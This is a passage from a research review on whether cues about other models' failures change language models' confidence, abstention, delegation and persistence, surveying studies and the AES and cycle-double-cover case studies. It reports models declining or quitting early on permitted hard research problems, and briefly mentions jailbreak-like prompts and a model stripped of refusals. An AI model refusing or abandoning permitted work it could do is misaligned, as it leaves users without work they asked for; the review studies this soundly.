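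The mechanisms behind stereotype threat in humans don't carry over directly to language models. A language model has no racing heart, and nobody has shown that it feels worry. The closest equivalent to an overloaded working memory may be a model using its limited reasoning tokens on the cue instead of the problem. Something like this happened in Jha and colleagues' experiment, where Qwen agents sometimes used up their tokens deciding which peer to observe.

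### Does a model count itself among AI models?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model's description of itself is really about that model. They measured nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations covering knowledge, honesty and misconduct. They then asked each model to predict its own results, and compared those predictions with the ones it made for "capable AI agents in general".

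The next table shows how well different predictions matched a model's actual results. A correlation of 0 means the predictions did not indicate where the model would score high or low, and 1 means they matched the pattern perfectly. In the knowledge test, models answered multiple-choice questions in a range of academic subjects and predicted how accurate they would be in each.

| Basis of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Knowledge test |
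|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' actual results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

A model's statements about itself predicted its results no better than its statements about AI in general, and less well than other models' statements about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but not of their own particular tendencies. Larger models weren't detectably better at predicting their own results.

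On the knowledge test, a generic answer may be nearly all a model needs, because models tend to do poorly on the same subjects. Only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to a particular model, so the test was not well suited to detecting self-knowledge.

If a model bases its view of its own abilities mostly on its view of AI models in general, a remark that AI models fail at something should affect its confidence, while a remark about one other named model might matter less. But a model can use the same estimate for itself and for AI in general without treating reports of AI failures as a threat. Researchers could test this by asking the model, after the failure cue, how likely it is to succeed and how likely a typical AI model is. If both estimates fell equally, the model would probably have revised its view of AI or of the task. A larger fall in the estimate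 for itself would suggest an effect specific to how the model judges its own abilities.

In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models predicted accuracy 7 points higher for themselves than for AI agents in general when given only a description of the knowledge test, and 2 points higher when shown the questions. So a model may agree that AI models do badly at something but still predict slightly better results for itself.

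### What happens when a model learns its name

A model may not know which model it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models the names of two AI systems and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and asked them to write one of the names after each word. GPT-4o scored 100% for self-preference if it always put "GPT" after words like "love" and the other system's name after words like "hate", and 50% if it showed no preference.

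| What told GPT-4o its identity | GPT over Claude | GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| The public website | 90% | 98% |
| Nothing (the programming interface, with no system prompt) | 51% | 53% |
| A line saying that it was ChatGPT | 91% | 94% |
| A line saying that it was the rival | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The system prompt, which gives a model its general instructions, probably explains the difference between the website and the programming interface. The website's prompt is thought to begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. Through the interface, GPT-4o's answers about its identity were so unreliable that it identified itself as Claude 2.0 when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was.

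The preference followed the name the model was given, even if the name was false. It also appeared for "Kingo", an AI model that Lehr and colleagues invented, so the models can't simply have learned to praise famous products. The effect was sometimes weaker. For example, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was GPT removed its preference for Gemini over GPT without clearly reversing it.

The mere mention of a name doesn't seem to explain these results, because "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the other model. Telling Gemini to be neutral and unbiased also didn't change its preference. Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence against role-play, but it isn't decisive, because a model can play a character who falsely claims to be unbiased.

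Researchers who test failure cues through an API can't assume that the model will interpret "ChatGPT models fail at this" as a statement about its own group. A null result might only mean that the model didn't connect the cue to itself. The cue should therefore come with a statement of the model's identity, and researchers should check that the model's responses are consistent with it.

However, pairing words with names measures something like liking rather than competence. A model could associate its name with "wonderful" and still predict that it would fail a math problem. Self-preference might even protect a model from a failure cue, if it led the model to give less weight to bad news about its own group.

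Assigning an identity creates another problem. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, although convincing evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks could do it. "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have this effect. They suggest that the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself, whereas the instruction to pretend led it to play a role.

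Suppose a model that solves 60% of some tasks is told that it is an older system that solves 30%, and believes it. If it then gives itself a 30% chance of success, it is underconfident by 30 points, but it has reasoned correctly from a false premise. Stated confidence can't distinguish this from threat. Forced accuracy is more useful, because a false belief about its name shouldn't remove the model's ability to solve the tasks. (Whether an identity also makes a model readier to adopt its group's answers is a question about conformity.)

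### Experts, laymen and random people

A model's stated confidence can depend on the person it is describing or playing, even when its accuracy barely changes. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now old models. They used multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to expert level. In one prompt, they asked how many of ten questions a person could answer correctly, and in a separate prompt, they asked for the answers.

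All three models gave higher estimates for an expert and lower ones for a layman. GPT-4o and Llama also gave low estimates for a randomly chosen person, while Claude's were closer to its accuracy in that role. Xu and colleagues show the size of these shifts only in a chart, without exact figures, and describe accuracy as "relatively consistent" across the roles. With roughly 1,500 questions, a role could still have changed accuracy by 2 or 3 points without the change being distinguishable from chance.

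This result is weaker evidence about self-assessment than it first appears. For the answers, the model was told that it was an expert or a layman. For the confidence estimates, it was given a description of a third person called A and asked how many questions A could answer. It's common sense that a layman will do badly at expert physics, so predicting this doesn't show that the model has lost confidence in itself. The prediction doesn't match the model's accuracy because the model answers with its own knowledge of physics instead of a layman's.

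Xu and colleagues used better-matched prompts for demographic roles. They told a model that it was, for example, a Hispanic woman aged 18 to 24, and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores in every demographic role. The gap was larger for women than for men, and larger for people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than for people in between. GPT-4o's estimates hardly varied, and accuracy changed little in any of the models. The findings on race are hard to use because the paper describes Asian roles as more confident than others in one place and as underconfident in another.

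These prompts assign the model to groups that face real stereotypes, and at least two models became less confident without a comparable loss of accuracy, whereas the human theory predicts that the stereotype harms performance itself. The prompts also didn't mention any stereotype or how other group members had performed, so they tested the effect of an identity, not of a failure cue.

### Training a model to react as if it were incapable

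In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (October 2026), Wu, Li and colleagues used training to change models' apparent beliefs about themselves. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about the self organise how a person thinks and acts. They used three pairs of opposing beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. They use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses, and make no claim about whether models have experiences.

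For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs, so the training sets differed only in the replies. Words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of replies. Wu and colleagues trained a separate version of each model on each set, then tested them on unrelated tasks.

The table shows the results for the incapable version minus those for the capable version. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 9, and the other differences are in percentage points. The Llama column covers three training runs.

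| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −2.27 to −2.33 | −1.50 | −0.73 |
| Answering "I don't know" | +6.8 to +8.7 | +15.8 | +11.9 |
| Stopping after hearing that an answer was wrong | +12.3 to +13.9 | +9.2 | +11.7 |
| Giving up on hard problems | +9.4 to +13.0 | +20.9 | +10.0 |
| Accuracy on factual questions | −0.5 to −1.5 | −4.0 | −0.5 |
| Accuracy on social reasoning | −8.2 to −10.9 | −8.9 | −4.2 |

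The "I don't know" result is the clearest case of a model becoming less willing to answer while its accuracy when forced to answer barely changes. Wu and colleagues gave models 817 multiple-choice questions with and without an "I don't know" option. Without it, the incapable version was slightly more accurate than the capable one in three of the five comparisons and slightly less accurate in the other two, and the gap never exceeded 2.2 percentage points. When the option was available, the incapable version gave it a probability of 10% to 20% on questions that both versions answered correctly, compared with 3% to 4% for the capable version.

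The stopping test is the closest to a failure cue, although it concerned the model's own failure rather than another model's. The researchers told each version that its answer to a mathematics problem was wrong, then compared the probabilities of replies that stopped and replies that tried again. The models didn't attempt the problems again, so the result is about persistence and doesn't show whether the incapable version would have solved fewer of them.

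All these figures compare two opposite beliefs, with no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from the capable version raising confidence.

The loss of confidence wasn't specific to competence either. The worthless version's confidence was 1.39 to 2.45 points lower than the worthy version's, about as large a difference as in the competence pair. A generally gloomy character may simply choose lower numbers. "I don't know" answers were more closely tied to the belief about competence, though less clearly in Gemma, where the other two pairs also raised them by 6 to 7 points.

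The fall in social reasoning is the best candidate for a real loss of accuracy. But the unlovable version was also 8.8 to 18.2 points less accurate than the lovable one, so doubts about competence can't be the whole cause. The questions described social situations in the first person, and a character who expects rejection might well misjudge what other people will do, which would be an error of biased interpretation rather than mental overload.

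Wu and colleagues also tried putting the belief in the prompt instead of training it in. In four models, a one-sentence statement that the model was incapable made it 21 to 34 points more likely to give up on hard problems than a statement that it was capable. Training had a smaller effect on the same models (10 to 21 points). The statement also raised "I don't know" answers by 2 to 9 points, though for Qwen3-8B the researchers counted only the effect of training as real. A sentence in a prompt can therefore make some models much less persistent, at least when it describes the model itself. None of the prompts said that other AI models had failed.

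### Threat or imitation?

These results have a simpler explanation than anything like stereotype threat. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and a person who calls themselves incapable usually goes on to hesitate, hedge and give up. A model could produce the same behaviour by imitating a less able speaker, without any pressure impairing its performance.

Several details of Wu and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation. During training, the system prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor, so it was learning a human character from the start. The researchers also presented the same reactions as the thoughts of someone called Sam. On a questionnaire about everyday situations, training on the model's own replies shifted Llama's choices toward the trained belief by 22.0 points, compared with 16.5 for training on Sam's thoughts. Judgements about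 Jordan, a person who never appeared in training, changed about as much as judgements about the model itself. If the belief had threatened the model's view of itself in particular, its judgements about Jordan should have changed less.

The new character didn't depend entirely on the original role, since between 44% and 88% of the shift on the questionnaire remained when the model had no system prompt or one that called it a helpful assistant. But we would also expect this if training had changed the character the model adopts by default.

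However, the factual results are evidence against full imitation. A less able speaker would know less, yet the incapable versions answered factual questions about as well as the capable ones. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' models predicted that a layman would score badly but didn't answer like one. The models seem to have copied a less able speaker's modesty but not the lack of knowledge. A failure cue might have the same effect. If so, we should expect more hedging and fewer attempts but little change in accuracy when the model has to answer.

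To distinguish stereotype threat from imitation, a researcher could keep the description of the model's ability constant and vary only the stated purpose of the test. Every prompt would describe the model as a highly capable AI system that solves 60% of questions like these, and would require it to answer every question. One version would add that the test measures a known weakness of AI models, another that it measures a known weakness of human students, and a third that it checks the wording of the questions.

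If forced accuracy fell from 60% to 54% only when the prompt attributed the weakness to AI models, imitation of a less able speaker couldn't easily explain the drop, because all three prompts describe the same capable speaker. Imitation would be the better explanation if accuracy fell only when the prompt described the speaker as less able, whatever the purpose of the test. If confidence fell while accuracy stayed at 60%, the result would fit neither stereotype threat nor thorough imitation.

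Even the first result would be ambiguous, because models' training data probably includes writing about stereotype threat. A model might imitate a capable person under threat, and so reproduce the human pattern without the human cause. The model's written reasoning could help distinguish these explanations. If the cue works by using up capacity, accuracy should fall most on problems with many steps, and the reasoning should contain remarks about the test or the model's own standing. Researchers could delete those remarks and let the model continue from the edited reasoning. If accuracy recovered, the remarks were probably interfering. Imitation should also produce mistakes on one-step questions, and it should weaken if the prompt asks for the most accurate answer possible, regardless of who is meant to be speaking.

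The experiment would need a lot of data because it has to test whether the cue about AI models lowers accuracy more for a model that identifies as an AI model than for one that has accepted another identity. Measuring this difference between two differences takes twice as many answers per condition as comparing two conditions. At 60% accuracy, detecting a 6-point effect 80% of the time would take about 2,100 independent answers in each of four conditions, and detecting a 2-point effect would take about 18,800.

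## Deciding whether to try, hand over or give up

Mentioning other models' failures can reduce a model's willingness to try through its confidence only if the mention lowers that confidence and lower confidence makes the model more likely to skip the task, hand it over or stop early. Two studies from 2026 tested whether confidence affects these decisions, but neither told the model how other models had done.

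### Confidence and abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Abstaining raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted by about 5 points, to 69.1%, but cut its number of correct answers by more than half. The prompt encouraged this caution by falsely warning that some questions might have no correct option and adding that it is "better to be safe than sorry".

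Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second much better than the question's difficulty did, but it left much of the variation unexplained. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Near that level, each 10-point drop in confidence made abstention about 12 points more likely. If a failure cue lowered confidence from 87% to 67%, and that drop had the same effect as a natural difference in confidence, the abstention rate would rise by about 24 points.

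This part of the study is correlational, so the researchers also changed confidence inside a model, Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with far more confidence in its answer than in abstaining, and 25 that it had answered correctly with only slightly more. They calculated the difference between the model's average internal activity on the two sets, then added or subtracted it while the model worked on new questions, a technique called activation steering. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence.

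Gemma answered 59.2% of the questions it attempted correctly when pushed toward low confidence, and 53.7% when pushed toward high confidence. But it attempted far more questions when pushed toward high confidence, so the share of all questions it got right rose from about 20% to 50%. It got about half of the extra questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so low confidence had made it skip many questions it could answer.

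The researchers attribute 67% of the steering effect to confidence moving from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence. These shares are hard to rely on. The model picks whichever option has the highest probability, and the measure of shifted confidence includes the probability of abstaining, so the measure is nearly the same thing as the choice. The researchers also built the steering pattern by comparing confidence in answering with confidence in abstaining, so the pattern may partly represent a tendency to abstain. The first-round confidence avoids both problems because the model had no option to abstain in that round.

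The models' stated confidence was worse than their output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it also predicted abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for those probabilities. A mention of another model's failure might therefore change what a model attempts even if it changes only the confidence the model states.

The wording of the choice can also have a large effect. When the researchers told models to answer only above a given level of confidence, the instruction had little effect on Gemma until they tried 20 rewordings and picked the most effective. GPT-4o was more cautious than its instructions required. Even when the required level was 46%, it abstained half the time at 80% confidence. An experiment on peer cues should therefore describe the option to decline in the same words in every condition.

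### One sentence of confidence or doubt

In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) studied *delegation*, which in their experiment meant calling a tool instead of answering unaided. They tested nine open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GLM-Z1 families on about 1,000 questions from each of two collections, StrategyQA and MuSiQue. StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions require several steps of reasoning from general knowledge, and the tool was a web search. MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from passages in the prompt, and the tool selected the relevant passages.

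The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answers each question with no tool available, which shows whether it can solve the question unaided.
2. It gets the question again with the tool available and decides whether to answer or call the tool.
3. The researchers take its reasoning from the second step, cut it just before the end, and add either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer."
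4. The model continues from the added sentence, reasoning further if it likes, and then answers or calls the tool.

Both versions have the same question and reasoning up to the added sentence, so only that sentence can explain a consistent difference between them. Saxena and Upadhyay measured the decision to delegate, but they never ran the tool calls, so they could not tell whether the help improved the answer.

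In one example, a Qwen3 model was asked whether Gandhi watched the television show *Bonanza*. It had already worked out that Gandhi died in 1948 and that the show began in 1959. After the sentence of doubt, it called the web search tool to confirm.

Saxena and Upadhyay call the size of the effect *sensitivity*:

S = (1/n) × Σ (Dᵢ⁻ − Dᵢ⁺)

Here n is the number of questions, and Dᵢ⁻ is 1 if the model calls the tool on question i after the sentence of doubt and 0 if it doesn't. Dᵢ⁺ is defined the same way for the sentence of confidence. S is the delegation rate after doubt minus the rate after confidence. It would be 100 percentage points if the model always called the tool after doubt and never after confidence, and 0 if the choice of sentence made no difference on average.

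S was positive for all nine models on both collections, with a median of 20.6 points. S was much larger for two bigger models, which Saxena and Upadhyay ran through hosting services on 250 questions from each collection. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's delegation rate changed by 67 and 70 points on the two collections, and MiniMax-M3's by 66 and 53.

The next table shows how often some of the smaller models called the tool. In the first column, the researchers cut the reasoning and let the model continue without adding anything. The neutral sentence was "This is the answer I arrived at."

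| Model and questions | Nothing added | Neutral | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, MuSiQue | 14.7% | 15.3% | 13.4% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MuSiQue | 7.8% | 8.2% | 6.9% | 45.2% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, MuSiQue | 18.9% | 18.9% | 18.2% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, StrategyQA | 76.6% | 74.7% | 59.8% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, StrategyQA | 76.9% | 45.4% | 57.0% | 95.9% |

The neutral sentence usually made little difference, but it cut Qwen3-32B's delegation on StrategyQA by 31 points, more than the sentence expressing confidence did. Perhaps saying that one has reached an answer sounds final. Researchers can't assume that a control sentence is neutral just because it doesn't mention competence.

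Doubt changed how often models called the tool more than confidence did. Across the 18 combinations of model and collection, the median change compared with adding nothing was a rise of about 13 points after doubt and a fall of about 3 after confidence. On MuSiQue, this is partly because most models rarely called the tool anyway, so confidence could not reduce their calls by much. But on StrategyQA, where eight of the nine models called the tool on 65% to 89% of questions, the median change was still a rise of about 13 points after doubt and a fall of about 6 after confidence. So a failure cue might affect willingness to try more than a success cue does, even when there is room for change in both directions.

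### Whether the right decisions change

Ideally, a model would delegate the questions it can't solve and answer the ones it can. Saxena and Upadhyay use this standard to judge *targeting*. They compare each decision after an added sentence with the original decision in the second step, and count a change as helpful if the new decision is the right one for that question:

WT = helpful changes / all changes

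L = WT − WT_rand

WT is the well-targeted share. WT_rand is the share that would have been helpful if the same number of changes had been made to randomly chosen questions, and L is the lift of WT over WT_rand.

The baseline usually isn't 50%. Suppose a model originally answers 80 questions unaided, 20 of them wrongly, and doubt makes it call the tool on 40 of the 80. If those 40 were a random selection, about 10 would be questions it needed help with, so WT_rand is 25%. If 16 of them were, WT is 40% and the lift is 15 points. If doubt made the model delegate all 80, WT would be 25% and the lift would be zero, because a model that always follows the sentence isn't selecting anything. (The actual calculation does this separately for each added sentence and each original decision, then combines the results.)

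The median share of changes that were helpful was 42% across the nine models, and the median lift over chance was only 2 points. Qwen3-4B did best. On MuSiQue, 78 of its 134 changes (58%) were helpful, compared with 39% expected by chance. Gemma 4 E2B did 8 points worse than chance on the same questions. DeepSeek and MiniMax reacted most strongly, but their lifts were between −1.1 and 4.6 points, so they were hardly better than chance at reacting on the right questions.

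This is less surprising given that the added sentence was the same for every question, so, like a failure cue placed above every question in a benchmark, it contained no information about which questions were hard. Any lift had to come from the model's own ability to predict its failures, which was weak. Without an added sentence, the models delegated more often on questions they would fail than on questions they would solve, but the median gap was only 5.6 points.

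The targeting results are also noisier than the sensitivity results. Saxena and Upadhyay repeated the experiment on 100 questions with three models, this time letting the models' outputs vary at random. Sensitivity was positive in every run, but the well-targeted share for the same model and collection varied by 13 to 43 points between runs.

They also replaced the tool with an expert that the prompt described as free and always correct. The models still answered unaided on 19% to 96% of questions, and 11% to 45% of those were questions they had failed in the first step. Concern about the cost or quality of help therefore can't fully explain why models keep tasks they should hand over, unless the models didn't believe this description.

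### From self-doubt to a rival's failure

The added sentences are about the model's own answer rather than another model's record. They are also written in the model's own voice and come at the end of its reasoning, whereas a peer cue normally comes from a user before the reasoning starts. With a peer cue, the model can therefore reject the cue or lose track of it as it reasons.

It isn't clear, though, that extra reasoning would weaken a cue. When Saxena and Upadhyay made models decide immediately after the added sentence, the median effect grew from 22 to 31 points on MuSiQue but shrank from 19 to 13 on StrategyQA.

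The closest variant to a peer cue attributed the judgement to someone else, as in "An expert is not confident in this answer." The effect was in the same direction for every model and collection, but the median effect was about 11 points, roughly half that of the first-person version. An outside opinion can therefore change whether a model delegates. A peer cue would probably have a smaller effect, because another model's failure is only indirect evidence about this model's answer, whereas the expert judges that answer directly. The model's own work on the question would also influence the decision and could outweigh the peer cue.

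### Two problems with a reputation

Question-answering experiments provide little evidence about long research tasks, where a model has to decide whether to start and, hours later, whether to continue. Two cases from July 2026 suggest that a problem's reputation can affect both decisions.

The first concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), one of the most widely used ciphers. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate how secure the full cipher is. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds. The attack is impractical even against this reduced version and does not break the full cipher.

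At first, the model would not engage with the problem. Its early runs ended with messages such as one explaining that it had found nothing because AES is "the most-studied block cipher in existence". That implies it had searched at least briefly, so it seems to have given up early as well as declined to start.

The researcher then wrote that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try" and need a good amount of prompting. Claude responded by rewriting the setup for its own agents so that they would look for new ideas, and this led to some progress on a 6-round version. The researcher next asked it to attack 7 rounds, and Anthropic counts only three substantive messages after that:

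- When Claude was still looking for simple attacks, the researcher compared it to a top researcher and asked for new ones.
- When it wanted to switch to another cipher, the researcher refused and asked for something worth publishing.
- The last message repeated that the goal was a hard finding and not low-hanging fruit.

The model found the main idea within days and then spent several more days refining it. It produced one billion tokens in total, at a cost of about $100,000.

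The remark that models don't try is an unusual peer cue because it attributes other models' failures to lack of effort. Under Bayes' rule, this should make those failures less discouraging. If other models give up on a problem whether or not they could have solved it, they fail equally often on the problems this model would solve and those it wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so their failure is no reason to lower confidence. But the message also made clear that the researcher wanted a serious attempt, and that alone could have been enough to make the model try.

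The second case is the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians proposed in the 1970s and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved. It concerns graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Howlett (2026) explains in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that the conjecture predicts a set of loops, called cycles, that together cover every line exactly twice in any graph where no single line is the only link between two parts.

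The instructions in OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* are mostly meant to keep the model from stopping early. OpenAI asked the model to assume that a complete proof exists and not to search the web to find out whether the problem was open, and told it "do not answer that it is open". OpenAI also ruled out partial results and explanations of why the problem is difficult, and told the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem before considering giving up. The prompt doesn't mention other models or praise the one it was written for.

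Most of the rest of the prompt is about managing up to 64 agents at once. The main agent had to keep several approaches going, hide the current favourite approach from most of the other agents, and have some of them look for errors. It also had to reject "vague optimism" from the agents, which would be an odd instruction if the aim were only to make the model more confident. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician whom Howlett interviewed, thinks most of the prompt is there to make the model put in enough effort.

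The instruction to assume that a proof exists also lets the model stop looking for counterexamples and put all its agents on the proof. Like a success cue, it implies that the task is possible. If the conjecture had been false, the instruction would have led all the agents to look for a proof that doesn't exist.

### Do models have outdated beliefs about themselves?

Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, argues that models' beliefs about their abilities lag behind what they can do. On this view, models became able to solve long-standing mathematical problems before they learned that they could. They therefore try to avoid such problems, and a user who persists can get results the model would otherwise have considered impossible.

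A lag of this kind is plausible because much of the text about AI in a model's training data describes earlier, weaker systems. That text therefore works somewhat like an outdated failure cue, and the model may underestimate how much it differs from the systems described.

To support the argument, Goedecke notes that older models asked to count from zero to one hundred would count to ten and then skip to 99 and 100, although continuing should have been easy. He makes a similar point about *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. DeepSeek-R1 replied that writing out so many moves was impossible. Goedecke therefore thinks the models declined to go past eight disks rather than being unable to.

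His own experiment suggests that both explanations may be partly right. He used a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. It readily attempted the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, but failed about halfway through, so willingness to try was not enough for it to succeed. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger and might have done better, but its unwillingness to try doesn't prove that it could have solved the puzzle.

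Goedecke also acknowledges that a model declining to write a thousand lines may have some awareness of its real output limit. If so, encouragement would only lead it to start something it couldn't finish.

The argument has to be consistent with the overconfidence that Suvarna and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues found on ordinary terminal and software tasks. Models could be overconfident on those tasks and underconfident about famous open problems if they judge a task mainly by how it looks. They would expect a routine-looking repair to be easy even when it isn't, and expect to fail at a famous problem even when they could find a proof. If so, a single adjustment to a model's confidence wouldn't correct both errors. General encouragement might improve its decisions about famous problems but worsen its overconfidence about software.

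Declining may also be reasonable given what the user probably wants. If an attempt costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of success, it is worthwhile only if success is worth more than $2 million. Most people who ask a chatbot to improve on decades of cryptography aren't offering a budget of that size. A model that gives a short, pessimistic answer could therefore be right about its chances in a short attempt. Telling it to work for at least eight hours changes the task, so it should estimate its chances again, even if its estimate of its own ability stays the same.

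### Was it the encouragement?

Neither company describes a control run with the same model, problem and computing budget but without the encouragement. In the AES case, the early runs can be compared with the later ones, but the later runs also had a new setup for the agents, a clearer goal and far more computation. In the cycle double cover case, OpenAI published only the prompt that worked.

Extra attempts can make encouragement look effective when it does nothing. Suppose a long run has a 10% chance of success whatever the prompt. A researcher sees two short runs fail, adds some encouragement and starts ten long runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the researcher would credit any success to the encouragement.

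Anthropic also reports that the same model improved the best attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, at about the same cost. A researcher occasionally advised it on things like keeping track of ideas, but Anthropic doesn't mention the model refusing at first or being encouraged to try. HAWK had faced only two years of expert review, so this is consistent with AES's reputation having discouraged the model, but the two projects differed in too many other ways to conclude that reputation was the reason.

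The HAWK work also shows that a system can succeed even when one of its agents gives up. Two agents investigated the idea that led to the attack. The first dismissed it as infeasible, but the second made it work, and they eventually agreed. With enough agents working separately, one agent's pessimism matters less, and nobody has to raise that agent's confidence. OpenAI's instruction to keep agents independent may have helped in the same way.

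Another problem is that companies mostly publish successes. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten long-standing problems and gave roughly $2,000 as the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions. Willison (2026) took this to be the cost per problem and pointed out that OpenAI didn't reveal how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. Similarly, users who encouraged a model to keep trying for a week and got nothing have less reason to publish their prompts, so the published cases can't show how often persistence works.

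These cases are also better evidence about the effects of a problem's reputation among people than about the effects of other AI models' failures. AES seemed unpromising because cryptographers had studied it for decades, and mathematicians had failed to prove the cycle double cover conjecture for half a century. Howlett reports that many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid looking for new proofs by mentioning humans' failed attempts, in which case the model itself supplies the failure cue.

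Human failure may be a poor guide to what a model can do. Sutherland suggests that experts and students spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which helps preserve that reputation. If so, fifty years without a proof is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because few people may have been trying for much of that time. The new proof was short and mostly combined existing methods, which supports this explanation. A model might react quite differently if told that an equally able model had worked on the problem for a week and failed, and it would have better grounds for pessimism.

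### Results from single prompts

OpenAI's later results suggest that at least one recent model doesn't need continued encouragement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results, after an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (Slashdot, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing.

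The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates its cost at $100 to $1,000, at most a hundredth of the cost of the AES attack. At least one major exception, a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took much more computation.

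The success of single prompts suggests that this model didn't need a person to talk it out of giving up every few hours. But a single prompt can contain a lot of encouragement, as the one for the cycle double cover conjecture did. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. The other prompts may have just stated the problem, or they may have included a page of instructions not to give up.

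The model was also newer than the ones in the July cases, and Goedecke had predicted that the problem would eventually solve itself. Reports of AI discoveries enter the training data of later models and can also turn up when a model searches the literature, so they act as success cues on a large scale. The October results therefore don't show whether encouragement never mattered much or whether it mattered in July but was no longer necessary for this model.

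Unlike the July cases, this release included a count of attempts. The model produced results for 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. According to Leech and colleagues, it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. To learn about willingness, we would also need to know whether the model stopped early on the other 3,600 or so, for example because a problem was famous, or used its full budget and failed.

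With this many problems, a company could test encouragement properly by using the same model and computing budget for each problem and varying only one sentence in the prompt. The sentence could state that other AI models had tried hard and failed, had given up without trying, or had succeeded, with a neutral sentence as the control. If the success rate under the neutral sentence were 9%, the experiment would need about 1,640 problems per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%, or usually fewer if every condition used the same problems.

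Half the runs should let the model stop at any point, and the other half should make it use its whole budget. If a failure cue lowered the success rate only when the model could stop early, the cue would be affecting its willingness to keep trying. If the success rate also fell when the model had to continue, the cue would be affecting the quality of the work, for instance by making the model choose less ambitious approaches.

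## Other models' answers and the model's own past failures

A prompt that mentions a rival's failure may also quote the rival's answer, and in a long task the transcript may contain the model's own earlier failures. Both differ from a failure cue, though they are easy to confuse with one. A quoted answer gives the model something to copy, and the model's own record is more direct evidence of its ability than a rival's result.

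### Following a wrong majority

*Conformity* means giving up one's own answer for the one others gave. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after a group of actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. People gave the actors' answer about 32% of the time.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted this experiment for 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used nine multiple-choice tasks, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison task. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it got the question again in a fresh conversation, along with the answers of seven scripted participants who all chose the same wrong option.

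conformity rate = trials where the model chose the majority's wrong option / all trials on questions it had solved alone

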